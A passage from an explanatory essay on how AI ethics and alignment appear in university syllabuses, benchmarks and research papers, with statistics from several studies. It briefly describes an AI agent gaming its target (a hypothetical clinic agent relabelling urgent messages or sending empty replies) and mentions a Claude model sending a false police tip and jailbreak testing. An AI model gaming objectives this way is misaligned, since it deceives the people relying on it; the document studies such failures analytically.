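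Some degrees go further by making ethics teaching compulsory. At the University of Amsterdam, every student on the master's programme in AI must take a technical course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022). Most of those students have technical backgrounds, so the requirement brings ethics teaching to people who might not have chosen it.

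Many degrees seem to cover less than official standards require. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025) quotes the criteria of ABET, which accredits US computing degrees. Universities must cover the effects of computing on individuals and society, and prepare students to consider legal and ethical principles in their judgements. A university can meet these criteria without a separate ethics course.

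A task force of three professional bodies wrote the profession's main curriculum guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023). According to Muzny and colleagues, the guidelines recommend 270 hours of core teaching for a computer science degree, 12 of them on AI. The 2013 edition gave AI no core hours. The 12 hours must cover five units: fundamental issues, search, basic knowledge representation, machine learning, and applications and societal impact. CS2023 also has a separate area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. Dougherty describes it as material for universities to spread across the curriculum, but he found no specific guidance for theory courses.

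Under the CS2023 guidelines, every computer science graduate should have spent some time on the social effects of AI. But Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. CS2023 is therefore better evidence of what senior members of the profession think students should learn than of what students do learn.

### "If time allows"

Researchers have counted how many technical AI courses cover ethics since at least 2019, when Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues published *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses*. They checked 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses from 20 leading US computer science programmes for any mention of a topic like privacy, fairness or bias. Of these, 36 mentioned one. Only 12% of the technical courses did, even though the researchers gave courses the benefit of the doubt.

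Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, then looked more closely at 20 of the technical courses that did mention ethics. One brought it up on the first day. Most left it to the last two classes, and one listed it as something to discuss "if time allows". Topics left to the last two classes tend to be rushed or dropped. A student might also reasonably conclude that the final topic matters least, though ethics could come last because students need to know what a model is before they can discuss what is wrong with one.

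For *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), Aljedaani and Parthasarathy searched 955 AI-related syllabuses from top US universities and found AI ethics in 83. Most of those courses gave it one or two sessions.

| | Sample | With ethics content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltz and colleagues | 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses, US | 36 | 19% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 3,395 computing courses, India | 75 | 2.2% |
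| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 955 AI-related courses, US | 83 | 8.7% |

In each study, ethics is absent from most of the syllabuses and covered only briefly in most of the others. The two American rows, 19% and 8.7%, are not evidence of a decline, because Saltz and colleagues looked at only 20 programmes and counted even a passing mention of ethics in a course description. The Indian figure is lower partly because it includes courses that have nothing to do with AI.

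### Where alignment appears

In 2020, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard published an analysis of 115 syllabuses from technology ethics courses, where one would expect a wider range of topics. Instructors had added the syllabuses to a public spreadsheet. The most common topics concerned law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science.

Garrett and colleagues studied a narrower sample of 31 AI ethics courses. Bias appeared in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, law and policy in 55%, and privacy in 32%. The topics closest to alignment were in the category "Future of AI", which appeared in eight courses (26%). It included superintelligence, the singularity and the future of human jobs, and students read about a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Some courses also discussed AI as a possible threat to human existence, which the researchers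 grouped with the meaning of life under philosophy and morality.

This placement may matter as much as the percentages. A student who learns about the problem of misdirected AI in a week on the singularity and the distant future will probably not connect it with the reward function she wrote for her reinforcement learning homework.

Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, tried to find topics without choosing them in advance. They took 123 syllabuses from the public spreadsheet, added 43 to cover more of the world, and ran a topic model on all 166. A topic model is an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It treats each syllabus as a bag of words, ignoring word order, and describes it as a mixture of topics. People then name each group based on its most typical words.

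The algorithm found ten groups. Five were about running a course, with words like "grade", "email" and "plagiarism". The researchers named the other five media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. None of them is alignment, but this is weak evidence that the courses left it out, because the method picks out words that distinguish some syllabuses from others. "Ethics" wasn't a topic either, because every syllabus came from an ethics course. The method would probably also miss a subject taught for one week in a handful of courses. Words such as "machine", "future" and "robot" did appear in the philosophy group, where Garrett and colleagues had also found some of the discussion.

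*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) provides a more direct count. Hooper coded the topics of 24 AI ethics syllabuses from 2023 to 2025. Only 9 of the 285 coded topics, or about 3%, fell under "Beyond the Horizon", her category for hypothetical future AI, including the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

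That figure isn't directly comparable to the much larger 26% from 2020, because Garrett and colleagues counted courses and Hooper counted topics. She counted each topic once per syllabus, so the nine codes could have come from as many as nine of the 24 courses, or 38%. Her category also isn't quite the same as alignment. For example, a session on an agent that deleted a customer's files last month would belong with her present-day topics, and she would have had no reason to record it separately.

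The Indian study has the most explicit mention. Of the 75 courses that covered AI ethics, 16% included "AI safety and robustness", a category that takes in reliability, resistance to attack and safe reinforcement learning. Eight courses (11%) covered concerns specific to generative AI, among which Mittal and colleagues list "value misalignment", misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text that a model reads). Even if all eight taught value misalignment, they would make up 0.24% of the 3,395 courses. A student who picked 40 courses at random would have about a 9% chance of taking at least one of the eight.

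Alignment appears in syllabuses, but seldom by name, and ethics courses mostly treat it as philosophy or prediction. The studies are less informative about technical courses, where an instructor might cover the same problem under a heading such as "reward design" that ethics researchers would probably not count.

### What one introductory course graded

Students pay attention to what earns marks, so assignments may be a better guide to what a course teaches than lists of topics. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning*, which Stanford put online in 2011, introduced a very large number of people to the subject before a new version replaced it in 2022. The original had short quizzes and eight programming assignments. Students fitted straight lines to data, sorted cases into two classes, recognised handwritten digits, trained a small neural network, diagnosed overfitting, built a spam filter, grouped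 and compressed data, and detected anomalies and recommended films. An automatic grader checked their code's output against the correct answers.

In the second assignment, the student plays a university administrator who uses past applicants' exam scores and admission results to estimate a new applicant's chance of getting in. The student earns marks for correctly computing a curve, a cost function, its gradient and a set of predictions. She doesn't have to ask whether the past decisions were fair, or whether the university needs a model that copies them.

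These assignments did teach students to distrust a simple score. In the last one, they chose the threshold at which to call something an anomaly, and because anomalies are rare they used a metric called F1 instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The clinic model that marks every message as routine is 96% accurate, but it has no hits, no false alarms and 400 misses, so its F1 is 0 / 400 = 0. A student who has done this exercise knows that a useless model can score well on some metrics. But she has learned to fix the problem by choosing a better metric, which won't help with an agent that games whichever metric she chooses.

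An introductory course from 2011 understandably had no assignment on alignment, since none of the systems students built could take actions in the world. It would be stronger evidence of a gap in what engineers are taught if current courses on building agents graded only whether the agent finished its task.

### Courses about alignment

Some universities now teach alignment as its own subject. Harvard offered CS 2881, a course on AI safety, in 2025 and 2026. The University of Pennsylvania has taught alignment as CIS 7000, and teachers in Japan have reported at AAAI, a large AI conference, on a seven-week course.

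Courses on alignment show that the subject can fill a syllabus, which was not obvious when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. But they are poor evidence about the ordinary engineer. Suppose 600 students a year take a university's introductory machine learning course and 30 of them choose a course on alignment. Those 30 probably include most of the students who were already worried about it. The other 570 may learn nothing about alignment, but a researcher counting courses would still record that the university teaches it.

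More students are now studying AI. Muzny and colleagues knew of 62 AI majors in the United States at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. They also cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that more students are earning AI-related degrees, with especially large increases at master's level. The number of majors reflects what universities offer more than what students want. A new degree can take a year or two to get approval, so the majors that opened in spring 2026 reflect earlier decisions. Neither the number of majors nor the number of degrees measures demand for alignment. If the new majors resemble the existing ones, most of their students will be able to graduate without a course on AI ethics.

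### What a syllabus leaves out

Garrett and colleagues warn against assuming that a topic missing from a syllabus was also missing from the teaching, as do Javed and colleagues. For example, a syllabus would probably have listed the lesson that Passi and Jackson watched only as "clustering", with no sign that the instructor had questioned his students' assumptions.

Relying on syllabuses could greatly understate how many courses cover ethics. Saltz and colleagues found no mention of ethics in 88% of technical courses. If one in five of those instructors discussed it anyway, the share of technical courses with some ethics would be 12% + (0.2 × 88%), or about 30%, which is roughly two and a half times the published figure. A researcher could check this by sitting in on a random sample of the courses whose syllabuses don't mention ethics. Without such a check, the published percentages are best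 read as the share of courses whose syllabuses mention the topic.

Syllabus studies can also overstate how much ethics is taught. Instructors may never get to a topic scheduled "if time allows". Those who are proud of their ethics content are probably more likely to post a syllabus or add it to a public list of ethics courses, so the samples may make coverage look better than it is. Mittal and colleagues suspected that their sample favoured instructors comfortable sharing their materials.

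Still, the topics listed on a syllabus are more relevant than unlisted discussions to what the training pipeline reliably teaches, even if the list understates what students hear. Students use the syllabus to decide what to revise, and the next instructor uses it to decide what those students already know. An aside about misspecified objectives may change how one class thinks, but students won't hear it when that lecturer is on leave.

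### Someone else's job

Universities that want to teach more ethics can create a separate course or add the material to technical ones. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, described the risk of relying on a separate course: "It's very easy to think about ethics as something someone else does," she told Tan (2020) in *Ethics In Tech*. At the time, computer science students at her university had to take one of five ethics courses, some of which weren't specifically about technology. A student could meet the requirement with a general philosophy course and never practise applying it to her own code.

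Javed and colleagues saw a similar division in the 166 courses they examined. Computer science courses tended to focus on designing responsible systems, courses shared between departments on evaluating them, and humanities and law courses on social effects and rules. They call these approaches Build, Assess and Govern, and worry that each group of students learns only its own approach. The differences between departments were often modest, and the categories depend partly on the researchers' interpretation. But the division would be awkward for alignment, because someone has to notice, while building an agent, that its target is a poor stand-in for what people want.

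The alternative is to embed ethics in technical courses. Fiesler, Muzny and colleagues argue in *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* that this shows students that ethical thinking is part of the technical practice of computing. Adding ethics this way can take very little time. Fiesler told Tan that her group rewrote existing assignments so that students programmed a personalised advertisement instead of a fortune teller. The coding was much the same, but the new assignment led to a conversation about Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political profiling. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers and computer scientists design short sessions together for existing courses.

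Embedding ethics in technical courses has its own problems. Chaspari and coauthors, describing a pilot in a graduate machine learning course, note that many instructors feel unprepared to teach ethics. An embedded session is also easier to cut than a whole course, and in the technical courses that Garrett and colleagues examined, ethics was often left until the end of term. Malazita and Resetar's experience with "Critical CS1" suggests that the rest of the course can undermine the new material.

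Neither design guarantees that students connect a harm with its technical cause. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) mapped six courses, all chosen because they dealt with both AI systems and social harms. Courses with more detail on algorithms tended to explain more clearly how harms arise, but gave less attention to governance and the settings in which people use the systems. Courses with more social criticism often left out how the systems produce the harms. The best courses combined technical detail and social criticism in a single project. Six courses are far too few to show how common this pattern is, but the distinction is useful for alignment, where a student could learn to repeat that AI may be dangerous without being able to find a fault in a reward function.

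Fiesler wants both a compulsory separate course and material embedded in other courses. That seems sensible if a university can afford it, since a specialist can teach the separate course in depth and the embedded sessions can show where the ideas apply. We would need experiments rather than syllabuses to learn whether either design changes what students notice later.

Dougherty discusses three objections that instructors tend to raise to embedding ethics in courses on the theory of computation: the subject is too abstract for ethics, its theorems have no moral content, and there is no time. He replies that choosing an abstraction means choosing what to leave out, that some theoretical results are about privacy and fairness, and that instructors of other crowded courses have found room. The last reply is not fully convincing, because 15-minute segments add up, and an instructor whose students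 are struggling with proofs may have better uses for the time. But two of his proposals are closer to alignment than almost any topic included in the syllabus counts.

One uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has some interesting feature of behaviour. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever delete a patient's message. For any program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation and deletes a message if *P* finishes. The checker's result for the new program would show whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

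Dougherty suggests that students use the theorem to examine claims about automated content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems. This would be a good exercise if the instructor also explained the theorem's limits. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, or restrict themselves to programs they know how to check. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that nothing about an AI system can be verified.

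The other proposal uses reductions, which turn one problem into another so that a solution to the second also solves the first. Dougherty points out that a company with an automated hiring system in effect asserts that hiring reduces to classification. The system keeps whatever its objective measures and discards the rest. He would have students add a short commentary to an ordinary exercise on reductions, in which they imagine a real use and name one thing the reduction fails to preserve. For the clinic's agent, the manager has reduced "answer the urgent messages" to "keep the number of unanswered urgent messages at zero", and the student would have to notice that this doesn't preserve whether anyone wrote back.

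## What benchmarks and research papers reward

Syllabuses cover only the start of an engineer's training. People who go into research learn much of the rest by reading papers, writing their own and finding out which ones get accepted. Their work is still judged on held-out tests, because a new method usually has to do well on a benchmark that other researchers also use. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes an AI team lead who said that a paper that "doesn't beat the benchmark" won't get published. This is an exaggeration, since conferences also accept theory papers, but few students would want to risk their first submission on a method that falls short of the benchmark.

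### A common test for speech recognisers

Benchmarks began as a way to choose between computers. Government buyers especially needed standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a similar arrangement for speech recognition, now known as the shared-task method. Every team trains on the same recordings and transcripts. An organiser holds back further recordings, scores every team's system on them with the same formula, and lets everyone compare the results.

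The usual formula for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words actually spoken

If a patient says "send the nurse to room nine" and a speech recognition system writes "send a nurse to room nine now", the system has substituted one word and inserted another. That is two errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 33%. Anyone can check that figure, even without an opinion about how speech recognition should work.

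Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the rise of benchmarking to a funding crisis. In their account, until the late 1980s funders mostly let AI researchers explore and trusted them to judge one another's progress through peer review and theoretical agreement. When the results disappointed, funding fell, and the US government steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Around then, Agre was finishing his doctorate at MIT among people who admired programs more for their originality than for their scores.

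Researchers also had reasons to like the method. Hardy and colleagues cite the linguist Kenneth Church's point that it made "hill climbing" possible. A team could change something, score the system, keep the change if the score improved, and try again the same day. Earlier researchers had waited for infrequent evaluations. Clear goals and ready-made data also let newcomers join without first mastering a theory, and the field grew.

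*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces benchmarking back to a set of hand-printed characters that the engineer W. H. Highleyman shared with other researchers in the 1960s. Sharing data first helped people collaborate. Government projects in the 1980s then made scores an official standard of progress. Finally, the Netflix Prize helped turn benchmarking into open competition, which the contest site Kaggle has since made routine. On this account, people adopted benchmarking for good practical reasons, without deciding that a high score was the purpose of research, and later students learned it as the normal way to do science.

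### Fewer datasets, more papers

Counting which datasets people use is one way to see how the method affected the field. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) did this for 43,140 AI papers from 2015 to 2020 (the count is from Koch, 2023, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*). They grouped the papers by task, such as recognising faces, and measured how unevenly each group's usage was spread across the available datasets.

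Researchers have used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly papers are spread across datasets. It is 0 when every dataset gets the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one of many datasets gets nearly all of them. If 80 of 100 papers use one dataset and four other datasets get five papers each, the coefficient is 0.6.

In most of the groups, papers concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Many papers also used data built for a different task. Datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Language research was a partial exception, with more datasets of its own.

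Some concentration on shared datasets is useful, because researchers can only compare two methods on the same data. But a small number of people then decide what data thousands of others use and how it is labeled. If the messages the nurse labeled "urgent" or "routine" became the standard benchmark for medical triage, researchers who had never seen the clinic would spend years making their models agree with her labels. Their papers would show steady progress even if she had been wrong about chest pain.

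Practitioners were willing to hear this criticism. The study won a best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Its data stop in 2020, before companies began to report a single language model's scores on dozens of benchmarks at once.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking has made AI an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursues knowledge in the same way. Their historical evidence comes from interviews and computational analysis. They credit benchmarks with giving scientists clear roles and letting the field absorb talent quickly, but they think benchmarks also make research conservative. A new kind of model tends to score worse at first than one that thousands of people have already refined, so researchers keep refining and enlarging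 the existing kind. Koch and Peterson connect this conservatism with slow progress on explaining models' decisions and on reducing ethical harms and energy use.

This argument seems plausible, although another, simpler explanation for the dominance of large neural networks is that they worked. We can't tell which matters more, because we can't observe how the field would have developed without DARPA in the 1980s. The part of the argument relevant to alignment concerns ideas that don't raise a score at all. A researcher who can check which goal a booking assistant has learned can't show the value of that check on a leaderboard for booking appointments, because the assistant with the wrong goal already scores near the top.

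### What highly cited papers praise

The text of a paper also shows what its authors expect readers to admire. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues selected 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the authors presented as a merit of their work.

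Such judgements are partly subjective, so two people annotated 40% of the papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which also reports the study, gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two annotators agree half the time, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 80% of the time. That is respectable, but people could still dispute the labels on individual sentences.

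The papers claimed performance as a merit more often than any other. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) puts the share at 87% of papers, a figure from the first version of the study, and performance still ranked first after Birhane and her colleagues revised their scheme. Generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty also ranked near the top. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

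A faster way to train any model has no particular social purpose, so a paper about it may reasonably not mention one. But the 100 papers in the sample are those that other researchers cite most, and a student looking for examples of good work would read many of them. She would learn that an introduction has to explain why the method is better than earlier ones but can skip what happens if it does something its users didn't want. NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements only in 2020, after all 100 papers had appeared.

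These percentages show what papers discuss, which can differ from what researchers care about. Authors have a page limit and write for reviewers. Someone who worries a good deal about reward hacking may leave it out of a paper on faster training because it has no bearing on whether the method works. Conversely, researchers who want a grant or good publicity sometimes describe ordinary work as a contribution to safety. Papers are good evidence of what authors think the field rewards, which is much of what a newcomer learns from them. But they don't help much in determining whether training, self-selection, incentives or reasoned disagreement explains what papers leave out, since all four would produce the same omissions.

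The problem is worse in studies that use only abstracts, because an author who writes two careful paragraphs about a method's dangers may still need all 200 words of the abstract to describe the method. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a similar idea to abstracts from many more subfields of computer science, and proposes extending it to introductions and full papers.

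### Safety scores that rise with ability

Researchers have also built safety benchmarks, which should encourage work on safety, but a model's score on them can rise merely because the model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

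They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is that weighted sum:

capability score = *w*₁ × (score on test 1) + *w*₂ × (score on test 2) + … + *w*₁₂ × (score on test 12)

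This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models across the twelve tests, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark they ranked the models by safety and by capability and measured how well the rankings matched, using Spearman's correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

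ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If two rankings of five models are identical, ρ is 1, or 100%. If two neighbouring models swap places in one ranking, the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The tests of ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
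|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Causes less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
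| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce a safer product without doing any work specifically on safety. The larger model would probably also be more sycophantic than its predecessor and know more about dangerous biology.

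ETHICS tests whether a model knows right from wrong in written scenarios, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does when it could gain by behaving badly. The clinic's agent could answer questions about honesty correctly and still relabel the urgent messages.

The choice of formula can make a more accurate model look better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose model C always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while model D always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but C's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and D's is 0.9 × 0.1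 = 0.09, so D looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't always prevent misuse. The bias test BBQ includes unambiguous questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones that reveal prejudice. Scores on the unambiguous questions mostly reflect reading ability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

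A property can be important even when its correlation is high. If truthfulness improves whenever models get larger, that is good news, and Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that making models larger won't fix. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so some of these relationships may have changed.

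Ren and colleagues' most contentious conclusion is that alignment theory, in which people reason from imagined disasters back to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for machine learning. The data support this less well than they support the other conclusions. The study's "alignment" benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure whose answers people like better, which was never the main concern of theorists worried about misdirected agents. A practitioner who learned the term "alignment" from a leaderboard would take it to mean something close to "helpfulness". Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks fail to capture dangerous edge cases, if such cases do persist in more capable models.

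### What 210 safety benchmarks test

A later and much broader review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks and found different faults. Most of these benchmarks test things like bias, harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks.

They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk. In 170 of them (81%), the builders wrote fixed prompts to test for a known risk. Another 33 search for new versions of a known risk, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. Five test for problems that machine learning researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom treat as safety problems, such as data that change after training. Only two could find a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated.

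Testing for known risks is sensible, and most car crash tests do it too, but it is easy to read too much into a good result. A fixed list of prompts covers only the harms that someone has thought of. The instructions for the Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police had the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely wholly or mainly on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of harm, and builders gave a principled reason for their scale in only 14 cases. A pass-or-fail benchmark would rank the clinic's model A above model B, although A does nine times the damage. And 68% of the benchmarks test a single exchange with the model. That is a serious limitation for alignment in particular, because an agent may take 29 reasonable steps in a task before it games its objective.

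How often people make a given request matters as well. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real chats, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. The formula multiplies the failure rate by the share of requests. This gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000 requests, for self-harm, and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 1 in 110, for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The failure rate is about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but because sexual requests are also more common, the expected number of failures in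 use is about 800 times as high.

A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below their standard 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol as about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A student who compared only the failure rates would miss this difference. The estimate is rough and based on survey data and assumptions, not a count of injuries.

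These measures still count how often a model fails on a single try, but someone who runs an agent all day needs it to be right many times in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

### People who don't trust the scores

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. The researchers among the interviewees mostly accepted a better score as progress, and one said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher".

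People who built products or advised on policy were more sceptical. A bad score could rule out a model, but they didn't consider a good score enough to justify releasing it. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product on the basis of a benchmark. A research scientist who worked on products said proposals to do this made him "very nervous". A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for comparing two people's health. Many of those who needed to know whether a model was safe built their own tests, often with help from subject experts.

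So people with similar technical backgrounds treat the same benchmark score differently depending on where they work. This suggests that incentives explain the difference better than training does, because a researcher's paper succeeds when the score rises, while a product team needs its product to work for users. The difference could also come from self-selection, if people who distrust benchmarks leave universities for companies. Hardy and colleagues' sample is too small to tell which explanation is right, and they recruited some participants through their own contacts.

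The people who build safety benchmarks seem no more trusting of them. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five, from universities and companies, for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Their benchmarks covered subjects like toxicity, bias and mental health. None described using published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and on users' logs and feedback. One said companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

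Several also did not know whether anyone used their published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated his. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, because prompts that appear online soon end up in the training data of new models. The others lacked money or fresh data, or had no sign that an update would be worth the effort. Developers get credit for releasing a benchmark but very little for discovering years later that it no longer measures anything.

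Two developers had different views on what to do when data labellers disagree. One held repeated training sessions to bring clinical experts closer to a common view of what counts as harm. The other thought the disagreement was informative, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another, and wanted benchmarks to record the range of opinion. Ordinary practice favours the first approach, because calculating a metric requires an answer to score against.

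Five interviews can't show what is typical, and none of these benchmarks was mainly about alignment. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that people who work with scores all day become unable to notice what the scores miss. The more worrying possibility is that the careful work happens inside companies, so students can read the published benchmarks but can't learn from that work.

### What safety papers use as evidence

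*Whose Safety?* covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, the share about safety, defined fairly narrowly, rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, for a total of 2,182 papers. The study also records what kind of evidence was used in each of these papers and in 4,226 papers on AI ethics.

| Type of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
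| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The internal workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

A paper can appear in more than one row. On this evidence, safety researchers have changed the subject of their research but largely kept the habits of the rest of machine learning.

Alignment concerns the difference between what a system does and what people intended. About 24 of the 2,182 papers study people, which is probably too few to establish what they intended. Studying models instead isn't necessarily a failing. More than a third of the papers look inside models, and that may be a better way to find out whether a model has learned to deceive than interviewing its users.

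The study classed only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, as mainly about scheming and deception, keeping control of AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *Whose Safety?* takes this to mean that the field rarely publishes on the catastrophes it warns about. But the count may leave out relevant work, because a language model gave each paper a single main topic based on its title and abstract. Another 398 papers were classed as mainly about training models to be aligned and 113 as mainly about supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and many of their authors may have had the same catastrophes in mind.

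The study also excludes preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on scheming first appears. It excludes dataset and benchmark tracks too, so the 93.8% doesn't come from counting papers written only to publish a metric.

### Should alignment become a benchmark?

Some safety researchers conclude from this history that alignment needs more measurement. They say machine learning makes progress on problems that someone has made measurable. A metric is easy to run, rivals get the same answer from it, and it can detect small improvements that add up over the years. It also lets students work on a problem without first accepting anyone's philosophy. Speech recognition grew this way. A doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that a public dataset "attracts technical people to work on that problem". Ren and colleagues begin their paper with a remark by the computer scientist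 David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." To fix bad safety benchmarks, they propose better ones, whose creators report how strongly scores correlate with capability and try to keep that correlation low.

Critics argue that a benchmark narrows a problem to the part that people can score. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Denton and colleagues objected to using datasets like ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to measure general progress in vision or language. They argued that no finite dataset can represent all of vision, and that a dataset's contents depend on who assembled it and why. They wanted researchers to use benchmarks for specific tasks and to rely on other methods as well, such as audits.

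Raji and her colleagues were writing about ability, but their argument also seems to apply to "safety", which is at least as broad a term as "vision". Yu and colleagues fear that safety scores will repeat the failure of some fairness metrics, which suited scholars, companies and journalists but left out what mattered most to the people affected. Some benchmark builders share the concern. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an industry consortium's test, acknowledges that benchmarks can mislead people and encourage narrow research goals.

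Alignment benchmarks have an added difficulty because gaming a score is one of the failures they are supposed to detect. Suppose someone builds a benchmark of 200 situations in which a clinic's agent could meet its target by cheating, and companies train their agents until none of them cheats in any of the 200. An agent could get a perfect score because it learned what the clinic wants, or because it learned to avoid those 200 tricks while still using one that isn't on the list, such as sending every patient an empty automatic reply. Keeping some of the situations secret and replacing them each year would help a lot, but somebody still has to think of the new ones, and that work doesn't earn a place on the leaderboard.

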